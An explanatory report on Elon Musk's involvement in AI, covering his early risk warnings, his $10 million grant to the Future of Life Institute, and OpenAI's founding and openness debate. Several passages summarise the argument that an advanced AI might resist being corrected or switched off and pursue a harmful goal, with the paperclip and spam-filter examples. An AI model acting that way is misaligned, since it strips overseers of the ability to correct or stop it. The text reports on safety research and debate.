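# Elon Musk as AI safety donor, OpenAI co-founder and owner of xAI

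## Who is Elon Musk in the AI story, and what are the organisations involved?

Elon Musk is the chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla and of SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company that now also owns his artificial intelligence (AI) business. He has been involved in AI development since 2012. He invested in AI start-ups and funded the first large grant programme in AI safety research. He co-founded and helped to finance OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, then left, founded a competitor called xAI, and sued OpenAI. For most of that time he has publicly warned that AI could destroy humanity.

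### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI and xAI both name it as their goal. "Superintelligence" means AI far beyond the human level.

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Loss of control includes a world in which people survive but can no longer correct or switch off the systems that run it.

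AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent severe harm from them. Researchers usually distinguish it from work that makes the systems more capable, although one experiment can do both. Musk made the same distinction in March 2015, when he told Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, that "vastly more effort" should go into safety than into advancing AI. Emerj, a publication on AI in business, includes the quotation in its dated collection of his statements.

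Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to move faster and take less care because others might get ahead. Suppose two companies would each like to spend six more months testing a model. If only one waits, it may lose customers, staff and investors to the other, so both release early, even though both would have accepted a joint delay. A new company adds another competitor to the race. Its founders may reply that adding a careful developer is better than leaving the field to careless ones, an argument often made by people who fear AI and build it anyway.

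A person has a conflict of interest when what they stand to gain in one role can influence how they pursue their duty or stated purpose in another. It can exist without misconduct. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict when that company appears before her, even if she would rule fairly.

### The organisations

The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced AI. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for a research grants programme run by FLI, as Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced (CSER 2015). FLI organised the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and it now grades AI companies on safety.

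OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Musk and the technology investor Sam Altman as co-chairs. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which capped investors' returns. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh profit alongside a public purpose named in its charter. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and holds a minority of its shares.

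Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023 and announced it that July. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot and family of models that he tied closely to his social network X, formerly Twitter. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. In October, Musk said he would rename it again, to SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026).

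### Musk's warnings up to 2014

In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk's biographer Isaacson (2023) traces his concern about AI to 2012, when Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, visited him at the SpaceX factory. Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to that list of threats. Musk thought about it for almost a minute, decided Hassabis might be right, and invested in DeepMind to monitor it.

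That account rests on what the two men remembered years later, but Musk gave the same reason for investing at the time. In June 2014 he told the business channel CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and Vicarious, another AI start-up, without seeking a return. Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, quoted him as saying that he liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on".

The CNBC interview was also one of Musk's first public warnings about AI. He said that AI might have a dangerous outcome and mentioned *Terminator*, but said he didn't know what anyone could do about it. When a host suggested escaping to Mars, he replied that the AI would follow pretty quickly. Emerj found an earlier, more playful warning from April, made when a conversation turned to a SpaceX server cluster named Cyberdyne Systems, after the company behind the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

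Users of LessWrong, a web forum where people have long discussed AI risk, posted part of the transcript under the title *Elon Musk interested in AI safety* and disagreed about how much he had understood. Some thought the film was a bad sign because it suggests a machine that is simply evil, and clever people who reject that idea may then dismiss the better arguments. Another user pointed out that Musk had taken a different lesson from the film, that the people who built the machine did not expect the result.

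In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about what might happen if machines came to far exceed human intelligence. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces two of Musk's Twitter posts. In the one recommending the book, he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the other, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that it looked increasingly probable that they were. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) dates the first post 2 August, while Pasick's copy is dated 3 August, presumably because of time zones.

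Bostrom argues that an AI could be dangerous without being hostile. Engineers give a system some measure of success to maximise, called its utility function. If the measure leaves out things people care about, a system much cleverer than its makers can score highly at the expense of those things. Gaining resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so the system may also try to stop people from correcting it. In Bostrom's best-known example, from 2003, an AI told to make paperclips uses everything within reach as material, including human bodies.

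Musk gave his own version in early October 2014, at a *Vanity Fair* conference. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reported his worry about a machine engaged in "recursive self-improvement" with a utility function harmful to humanity. Recursive self-improvement means that a system improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and so may quickly surpass human abilities. In the passage that Emerj transcribed, Musk imagined a system assigned to eliminate spam email, for which the most effective method is to eliminate humans. *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had long made the same case, describes Musk's comments as apparently "heavily informed" by Bostrom's book. MIRI had reasons to welcome a famous ally, but its reading looks right, because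 the spam example is the paperclip argument with a different goal.

Musk gave his most quoted warning about AI on 24 October 2014, at a symposium for the centenary of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He was there to discuss rockets with the head of the department. MIT News' *AeroAstro turns 100* reports his remarks on reusable boosters and on a Mars colony as "insurance" against extinction, but does not mention AI. The warning was his reply to a question from the audience, which The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* quotes in full. The questioner asked whether Musk planned to enter the field himself and whether AI was close to ready.

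Musk answered neither part of the question. He said people should be very careful with AI, and guessed that it was probably the biggest existential threat. He was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be some regulatory oversight, national and maybe international. He then said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," and joked about the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon.

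The headlines focused on Musk's remarks about "summoning the demon" and the "biggest existential threat". *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) opened with the second remark and said Musk had given the warning "in no uncertain terms", though he had offered it as a guess. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes in full his call for regulation, which Emerj thought more revealing. Musk had joined CSER's advisory board several months earlier.

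In November he went further and gave a timeframe. In a comment on Edge, a website where scientists and technologists debate, he wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" lay within five years, or ten at most. He cited inside knowledge, writing that readers without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" could have no idea how fast the field was moving. The comment later disappeared from the site, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. The ten years ended in November 2024, but the forecast is hard to score because he never specified what would count as seriously dangerous.

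### His roles from 2012 to December 2026

| Dates | Role | What he did | Overlap with other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to January 2014 | Investor | Held a stake in DeepMind until Google bought the company | No |
| 2014 | Investor and adviser | Invested in Vicarious; joined CSER's advisory board | Yes: AI investor and adviser on AI risk |
| January 2015 | Donor | Gave $10 million for FLI's grants programme | Yes: donor and CSER adviser |
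| December 2015 to February 2018 | Co-chair of OpenAI | Co-founded the laboratory and gave it money | Yes: safety donor, co-chair, and head of Tesla, which was developing its own AI |
| February 2018 | Departing director | Left OpenAI's board, citing a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work | Yes: head of Tesla, and donor to OpenAI until 2020 |
| From February 2023 | Critic | Challenged Altman over OpenAI's for-profit arm, then attacked the company in public | Yes, from March 2023 |
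| From March 2023 | Founder and owner | Incorporated xAI; signed FLI's pause letter the same month | Yes: critic, competitor and supporter of a pause |
| From February 2024 | Litigant | Sued OpenAI; a jury rejected his claims in May 2026 | Yes: critic, competitor and litigant |
| February 2025 | Bidder | Offered, through xAI and other investors, $97.4 billion for OpenAI | Yes: litigant, competitor and would-be buyer |
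| August to December 2026 | Customer | Acquired, through SpaceX, the coding tool Cursor, which uses OpenAI's models | Yes: competitor, litigant and customer |

Musk kept contributing to OpenAI for about two years after he left the board. xAI had existed as a legal entity for four months when he announced it. The arrangement over Cursor nearly ended soon after it began, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would stop supplying its models. OpenAI did not lift that restriction until 2 December.

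Other people in the field could see the overlaps. The New York Times described a retreat on AI at which Musk sat on a panel about superintelligence. He had given FLI its $10 million and co-founded OpenAI, both in 2015. Hassabis, who by then ran DeepMind inside Google, was also at the retreat. Musk and Altman had created OpenAI partly to counter Google.

### How one role can affect another

A donor has leverage for as long as the recipient needs more money. A donor who pays in instalments can withhold one, attach conditions to the next, or offer a larger sum in return for control. The recipient may also anticipate the donor's wishes without being told. The donor has less leverage once other funders arrive, and little from a gift already made without conditions. A buyer has a different kind of leverage, because directors have to consider a serious offer. OpenAI received the $97.4 billion bid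 while Musk's lawsuit against it was under way.

Several of these roles come with access to information. In 2014, one LessWrong user wondered how a stake in DeepMind would help Musk keep an eye on AI, and guessed that such companies might tell investors things they would not tell others. Directors see much more than investors, including research plans and budgets, and they keep that knowledge after they resign. It can make a warning better informed or help a competitor. An owner can also restrict access to information. According to Isaacson, in July 2023, the month Musk announced xAI, he temporarily limited how many posts Twitter users could view each day, to stop Google and Microsoft from collecting them as training data.

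Hiring connects the organisations because few people can build the most advanced systems, and many of them care what their work is for. A founder with a record of concern about safety may recruit researchers who would turn down an ordinary technology company. Musk also knows whom to ask through contacts he made as an investor or co-chair. To start xAI, he recruited Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at DeepMind. Staff also leave xAI for OpenAI, and xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information that former employees had allegedly brought with them. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026. She found no plausible allegation that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used it, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

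The trust or suspicion Musk attracts in one role can carry over to his others. A donor to safety research who asks for regulation seems to have nothing to gain from it. When the owner of an AI company asks for the same rules, people may suspect that he wants to slow his rivals, or they may take him more seriously because the rules would bind him too. In 2017, six years before xAI existed, a writer for Emerj wondered whether Musk wanted Google and Facebook regulated for his own advantage, and thought it "somewhat unlikely".

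Legal standing is the right to bring a case, and a claimant normally has to show that he was injured himself. A member of the public who believes OpenAI has abandoned its mission will usually not get a hearing, but a donor who says he gave money on particular terms has a better chance. Musk sued OpenAI as a co-founder and donor, and a jury rejected his lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

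As a competitor, xAI has also brought an antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI over the integration of ChatGPT into Apple's devices. Lawsuits are also a way to get information, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, within limits that the judge sets. xAI settled with Apple, and OpenAI, still a defendant, asked to see the terms. The court refused because it found the settlement irrelevant to the remaining case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

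## What did the 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute pay for?

Musk's $10 million gift paid for most of a single round of research grants, which FLI awarded to 37 teams in July 2015. The grants followed FLI's first conference, held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January that year. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) described the conference's goal as finding research directions that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. Jaan Tallinn paid for the whole event, which had 79 participants, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016).

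The conference led to an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", meaning roughly that systems should work reliably and do what people want. FLI published a list of research priorities with it. The signatories included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. Musk gave their agreement as his reason for donating. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, in a statement FLI repeated in *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

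### From the pledge to the awards

FLI announced the pledge on 15 January and opened applications a week later. It offered about $6 million in the first round and kept $4 million for later. The call excluded research that aimed only to make AI more capable. Academics and nonprofit researchers in computer science, law, economics, policy and other fields could apply for funding for projects of up to three years.

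About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, more than 17 times the sum available. Sixteen reviewers assessed the proposals in two stages. Between the stages, FLI emailed applicants that smaller budgets would improve their chances. It expected $250,000 proposals to succeed much more often than $500,000 ones, and $100,000 proposals to do better still. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reproduces the email, which ends by urging applicants to lower their budgets however they could.

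The panel made its final choices in late June. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced the 37 winners on 1 July, after a review he called "grueling". The acceptance rate was 12%, and FLI granted about 6% of the total amount requested.

The 37 grants on FLI's list total $6,704,830. The median grant was $125,000. The average was about $181,000, or about $145,000 without one grant of $1.5 million. Many recipients had to spread the money over three years.

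### What the grants studied

These seven grants show the range of recipients and sizes:

| Recipient | Sum | Question or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, University of Oxford | $1,500,000 | A research centre, shared with Cambridge, on policy for advanced AI |
| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | $342,727 | How can an AI system learn what people value? |
| Percy Liang, Stanford University | $255,160 | How can a system detect its own failures and stay reliable? |
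| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | How can designers align a superintelligent system with human interests? |
| Owain Evans, University of Oxford | $227,212 | How can a system infer people's values when people often choose badly? |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford University | $88,050 | A summer programme in reasoning and cognition |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts (a project at MIRI) | $49,310 | When might AI reach the human level, and will progress come in jumps? |

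Evans's project aimed to improve on the algorithms that economists and computer scientists already had for inferring what people want from their choices. Those algorithms assumed that people always choose the best way to get what they want. If a woman puts off her tax return until the last night, for example, such an algorithm may infer that she prefers to do it late. Evans proposed to model procrastination, impulsiveness and limited knowledge, so that the algorithm could separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. He planned to compare the results with people's own accounts of their preferences.

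MIRI's team worked on the danger that a capable system might resist correction, a central concern of Bostrom's book. MIRI wanted better mathematical models of a "corrigible" agent, one with no incentive to resist. It compared the work to the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived in 1903, long before anyone could build a rocket for spaceflight.

AI Impacts tried to estimate when computers would have enough power to match the human brain, and collected historical cases of sudden technological progress. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) wrote that the FLI grant and $8,700 from Bostrom's institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

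Bostrom's much larger grant went to his Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and to CSER at Cambridge, where Musk was already an adviser. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the money would make FHI the world's largest institute working on responses to smarter-than-human machines.

Other teams studied more immediate problems. Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to examine human control over autonomous weapons, and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan received $200,000 to study AI threats to the financial system. Only one of the 37 titles mentions a deep network, the kind of system that ChatGPT and Grok would later use. Fuxin Li of the Georgia Institute of Technology received $121,642 for that project, *Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong*.

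### Why Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking project created by GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, also contributed $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and now the head of the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that with only $6 million, the panel would have to reject promising projects. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI that it planned to give at least $1 million.

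The terms of Musk's gift were another reason. His contribution to the round was capped at $6 million, and FLI had to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If half of the first year's money went to one-year projects, for example, FLI would have commitments of only $1 million in each of the next two years, and $2 million would go unused. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction. Lempel also helped stretch some one- and two-year projects over a longer period so that they could draw on Musk's money.

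Open Philanthropy regarded this as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety, and it also worried that talented researchers whose proposals failed might give up on the subject. It also hoped that a potential funder would get a say in the process. In a later review, Open Philanthropy said that Amodei had argued for 11 proposals to reach the second stage. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Its staff thought the ten would probably have been rejected in the first round without him.

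Open Philanthropy had reservations about the grant. FLI was both a partner and a fundraiser, so it had reason to present the applications favourably, and Open Philanthropy found fewer very strong proposals than FLI's estimate had implied. Open Philanthropy also thought that pressure to cut budgets might have led strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw, which may partly explain why the winning proposals included so little work on deep learning.

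### How much of the $10 million can be traced

Published totals for the round differ. FLI announced awards of about $7 million in July 2015 and reported $7.1 million in its annual report. The listed grants add up to $6.7 million, and FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the total as $6.5 million. Some projects may have ended early or received less than planned. If all of Open Philanthropy's contribution went into grants, Musk's share was between $5.3 million and $5.9 million.

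FLI spent a total of $2.9 million in 2015, and 89% of that, or about $2.6 million, went to the research teams. Most of these payments were first instalments. Because of how FLI received the money, it had to issue a three-year award as three one-year grants, which made it hard for some recipients to plan hiring.

The money passed through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in a donor-advised fund, which is an account held at a charity. The donor gives up ownership of the money but may recommend where it goes. Gifts made this way are hard for outsiders to trace because the charity does not have to publish what each account receives and pays out.

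It is unclear from FLI's first notices when Musk paid. Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, wrote on 22 January that Musk had "decided to donate" the money, and in the newsletter ten days later that he had donated it. The limit of $2 million a year suggests instalments, but Musk could also have paid all at once and let the fund release the money gradually.

FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever research areas proved most promising, but it does not appear to have published an account of what happened to that money. Open Philanthropy later gave FLI $100,000, mainly to organise another competition for technical research. The $4 million may have gone to that competition's winners, but this is a guess. The lack of a public account is not evidence that Musk broke his promise.

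### Did the gift launch the field?

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* credits Musk with seed funding for "the world's first academic grant program in AI safety". Open Philanthropy agreed that no one had held a formal competition in the field before. It was not a neutral judge, because it also funded the programme, but it had studied the field closely before deciding to give.

The case that the gift created the field is weaker. MIRI, FHI and CSER were already working on the dangers of advanced AI, and Bostrom's book had come out the previous summer. These groups also had other donors, including Tallinn, who co-founded CSER and FLI and has given money to FHI and MIRI, as Fortune (2020) reported. Musk said the researchers' open letter moved him to give, so prominent scientists supported the work before he funded it. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015, before FLI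 had awarded any grants, and would probably have begun funding research without him, though perhaps more slowly.

The best evidence of what the grants changed is a review Open Philanthropy published after the projects had run for 18 months. Its staff thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. They thought nine others were unlikely to have happened without the competition, and promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Those 13 projects were about a third of the 37 funded.

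They were less sure about the rest. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and had taken an early interest in AI risk. Those recipients were "somewhat likely" to have done similar work anyway, and at least some of the six policy and strategy projects would probably have gone ahead too. About eight of the 37 grants had fallen below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy offered its money, so Musk's donation alone might have paid for around 29, unless FLI had made the other grants smaller to fund more.

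The reviewers also became more worried that some academics had described their existing research as safety work to get a grant. That makes the $105 million in requests weaker evidence that hundreds of researchers were waiting for a chance to enter the field. Many of the projects were small. Open Philanthropy was surprised that three-year projects often cost only about $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected to pay for one graduate student.

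The review may have been too kind. Daniel Dewey, one of the two staff members whose judgements it relies on, had helped FLI run the competition while he worked at FHI, which shared the largest grant. FLI staff read the text before publication. GiveWell had also disclosed friendships and working relationships between its staff and several applicants. These connections would tend to make the review more favourable, so its doubts about how much the grants changed deserve some weight.

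The programme may have had wider effects. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from it, and 87 workshops that grant recipients had organised or attended. Steinhardt held one at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading conference in the field, and Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped. The US National Science Foundation also included language similar to FLI's in one of its calls for proposals, after Russell argued for doing so. But the official who consulted Russell did so partly because of the open letter, which did not depend on Musk's gift.

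Musk paid for most of the first competition that invited academics from neighbouring fields to join AI safety research. Some of them probably started earlier than they would have otherwise, but on this evidence Musk did not launch the field.

### Musk's giving to AI safety since 2015

Musk gave FLI money at least once more. Teslarati, a news site that covers his companies, reported a $4 million donation in 2022 from his charity, the Musk Foundation, though the tax form behind the report appears to cover 2021. The amount equals the part of the 2015 pledge that FLI had held back, but that may be a coincidence, and no public source links the two.

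If Musk paid the pledge in full and the later gift was separate, he has given FLI $14 million. FLI's largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave it $665.8 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. In 2025 FLI gave $26.7 million to other charitable organisations, more than two and a half times Musk's original pledge.

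FLI's recent accounts suggest that Musk can have given it little more in recent years. Its income in 2023 was $624,714, of which one individual gave $600,000. FLI reported in an earlier version of its *Finances* that it received only $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024 and covered the rest of its spending from its endowment. For 2025, the Bundestag lobby register (2026), where groups that lobby the German parliament disclose their funding, shows donations of about €38.5 million. All but at most €40,000 of that came from the Lightcone Foundation. FLI also refuses money from companies that are trying to build AGI, and names Musk's among them.

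Musk has far more money available for charity than these sums. The Musk Foundation held $14.7 billion at the end of 2024, making it the fifth-largest private foundation in the United States. Internazionale's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), a translation of an Economist investigation, describes a foundation with three directors and a 33-word website. The website lists AI safety among the foundation's causes.

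The Economist examined the Musk Foundation's tax filings from July 2020 to the end of 2024, a period in which the foundation gave away about $1 billion. More than 58% went to another charity, called The Foundation, which supports science and engineering schools. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's family fortune, runs that charity from the same address as the Musk Foundation. FLI received $4 million, about 0.4% of the total.

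US law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, with an extra year to make up any shortfall. On $14.7 billion, that is about $735 million a year. The Musk Foundation relied on the extra year every time in the filings The Economist studied, and still had about $400 million to make up at the end of 2024.

*Elon Musk spends about an hour a week* (Tronco, 2026) reports, from the Musk Foundation's filing for 2025, that it gave away nearly $400 million, down from a record $474 million the year before, while its assets grew to about $16 billion. More than $310 million went to a recipient called The Foundation. None of the recipients Tronco names works on AI safety. Two of them, an anti-poverty group that received $5.9 million and a hospital charity that received $9.4 million, are in the Memphis area, where xAI runs its largest data centres.

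Between 2020 and 2024, Musk's foundation gave close to $100 million, nearly a tenth of its giving, to Fidelity Charitable, which manages donor-advised funds. Another $20 million went in 2025 to a fund there that Musk advises. Part of that money could have reached AI safety groups without any public record that it came from him. The figures also leave out his donations to OpenAI, which were several times larger than the FLI pledge.

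Musk gives so little, by his own account, because he regards his companies as his main contribution to humanity and finds it "very difficult to give money away for the reality of goodness". That difficulty applies less to AI safety than to many other causes, because by 2015 he had found an organisation that could run a competition, recruit expert reviewers and distribute several million dollars within months.

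## Why did Musk help found OpenAI, and how much did he give it?

Musk helped found OpenAI because he feared that Google would build AGI first and control it. He gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. That made him one of its largest donors, but he had told a co-founder that he would cover any part of a $1 billion commitment that other donors did not provide.

### DeepMind and the quarrel with Larry Page

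According to Isaacson, Musk's stake in DeepMind cost him $5 million. Musk was then a close friend of Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, and the two often argued about AI. At Musk's birthday party in 2013, Page said it would not matter if machines one day surpassed people, because that would be the next stage of evolution. He called Musk a "specist", meaning someone biased in favour of his own species. Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human.

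At the end of that year Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind. His stake in DeepMind let him monitor the company but gave him no say in who owned it. He and a friend, the investor Luke Nosek, tried to raise enough money to stop the sale, and Musk told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. They failed, and Google's purchase became public in January 2014.

Isaacson published this account ten years later, after spending long periods with Musk, so it probably leans towards Musk's version. Emails from the time show that Musk had this fear, but they don't confirm the scene at the party. In February 2016 he wrote to OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Three days earlier he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of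 succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

Both messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of emails released through Musk's lawsuit and on OpenAI's blog. The collection is incomplete and partly redacted, and the two sides chose much of it to support their cases.

### The argument for a new laboratory

The idea of OpenAI came from Altman, who then ran Y Combinator (YC), an investor in start-ups. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

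In June Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people would decide how to use the technology when the right course was unclear. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

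These emails and the interviews that Musk and Altman gave at the launch contain an argument with four steps:

1. People will build AGI sooner or later, and nobody can prevent it.
2. Google is likely to get there first, and no single company or person should have that much power.
3. The world is safer if many people have AI of similar strength, because together they can restrain anyone who misuses it.
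4. A nonprofit can share the technology widely because it has no shareholders to enrich.

Musk and Altman concluded that they should build AGI themselves, in a nonprofit that shared its work. Their argument also depends on the assumption that a new competitor would make AGI safer without making everyone hurry, which they did not discuss in the published emails.

In November 2015, Musk told Altman that the proposed structure did not seem "optimal" and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) quoted this in a blog post as evidence that he had doubted the nonprofit form from the start. He did doubt it, but his specific complaint was about a plan to pay researchers partly in YC stock, which he thought would confuse their incentives.

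### Would sharing the technology make it safer?

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published the best-known objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so he wins any fair race. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join his team and give him a lead. If he then publishes his methods, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download them, skip the remaining tests and switch the system on.

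Alexander's case depends on AI improving very quickly at some point, in what he called a "hard takeoff". His main evidence was evolution, which took about 20 million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. A similar jump in AI would leave developers little time between a system too weak to worry about and one too strong to stop.

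Alexander also assumed, as Bostrom does, that an AI much cleverer than its makers might stop them from correcting it. He agreed that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if AI instead improved slowly and people could easily adjust it.

He also thought that even a world ruled by Google would be far better than one in which AI had killed everyone. People had once feared that Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google overtook it. Governments, too, can break up a company that grows too powerful. His main disagreement with the founders was that they worried about who would control a superintelligent AI, while he thought that anybody controlling it at all would be a victory.

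At OpenAI's launch, the journalist Steven Levy had already asked Altman and Musk whether they would be empowering a "Dr. Evil". Altman said that most people are good, and that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor. That is a reasonable answer about misuse, but it doesn't address the case of Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but loses control of his own system.

OpenAI's founders discussed Alexander's objection in private two weeks later. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is hidden sent Musk the essay and asked for his counter-arguments, and Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, summarised the objection fairly and accepted much of it. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it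 was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

This differed from what Altman had told Levy, that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. In a post after Musk first sued, OpenAI (2024) used the exchange to argue that Musk knew the mission did not require it to publish AGI. The post left out the end of Sutskever's sentence, where he said that sharing everything was definitely right in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". The full sentence still supports OpenAI's point about AGI, but it suggests that the founders valued openness partly as a way to hire people.

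A one-word reply is weak evidence of what Musk believed he was agreeing to. But he approved a similar statement that March, when *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer saying that doing so was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk told him it sounded good.

Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* examined the same question more formally. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A developer with only a small lead would lose it by pausing to add a safety mechanism, or by using one that made its AI slower.

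Bostrom accepted Musk's main claim, that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI. He doubted that having many AIs would keep people safe, because systems built from the same published code might all share the same flaw. He also compared people to the other hominid species that once lived alongside modern humans, which did not benefit from there being many competing humans. He favoured openness about safety methods and goals, and thought openness about code and science was probably good for the time being but risky in the long run.

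That is close to what Sutskever had told Musk privately. The objections therefore apply fully to the policy OpenAI announced but much less to the one its founders seem to have intended.

In *Clopen AI* (2016), Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), looked for a compromise. She thought that developers should share papers and data but never all the code needed to run an AGI. They might publish the part that defines the system's goals, so that the public could check it, and withhold the part that makes the system good at achieving them. FLI, which Musk had funded in 2015, also republished Alexander's essay on its website, giving space to critics of his next project.

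Musk came to worry about who might use OpenAI's work. In July 2017 he sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plans for AI and commented that "they will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop".

### Did OpenAI make the race worse?

Other critics objected to the laboratory's existence, regardless of what it published. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that an AI race is dangerous because making an AI capable is probably easier than giving it the right values.

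The founders' emails give this charge some support. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later Musk called for "a high sense of urgency" and wanted a significant result within six to nine months. When Brockman asked how far to go in matching Google's pay, Musk told him to go higher.

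So OpenAI competed hard from its first day, at least for staff. It is much less clear how much closer this brought AGI. Many of the people it hired would otherwise have done similar work at Google or Facebook. Alexander had also heard from people in the field that competition was already heating up before OpenAI existed, and wondered whether its founding was an "act of desperation" by careful people who needed to get ahead. Brockman presented it as careful, writing to Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

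The same day, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run Tesla's AI work, emailed Musk about a further weakness in the open approach. He argued that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google, and that by publishing its research it might be helping Google, the company it was set up to oppose, "for free". Google could copy any advance almost immediately and apply it with far more computing power. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and called it "exactly right".

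Several companies, including OpenAI, now build leading models, so Google does not have the monopoly the founders wanted to prevent. The founders may not deserve all the credit, because Google and Facebook published much of their own research, and other competitors could have built on it without OpenAI.

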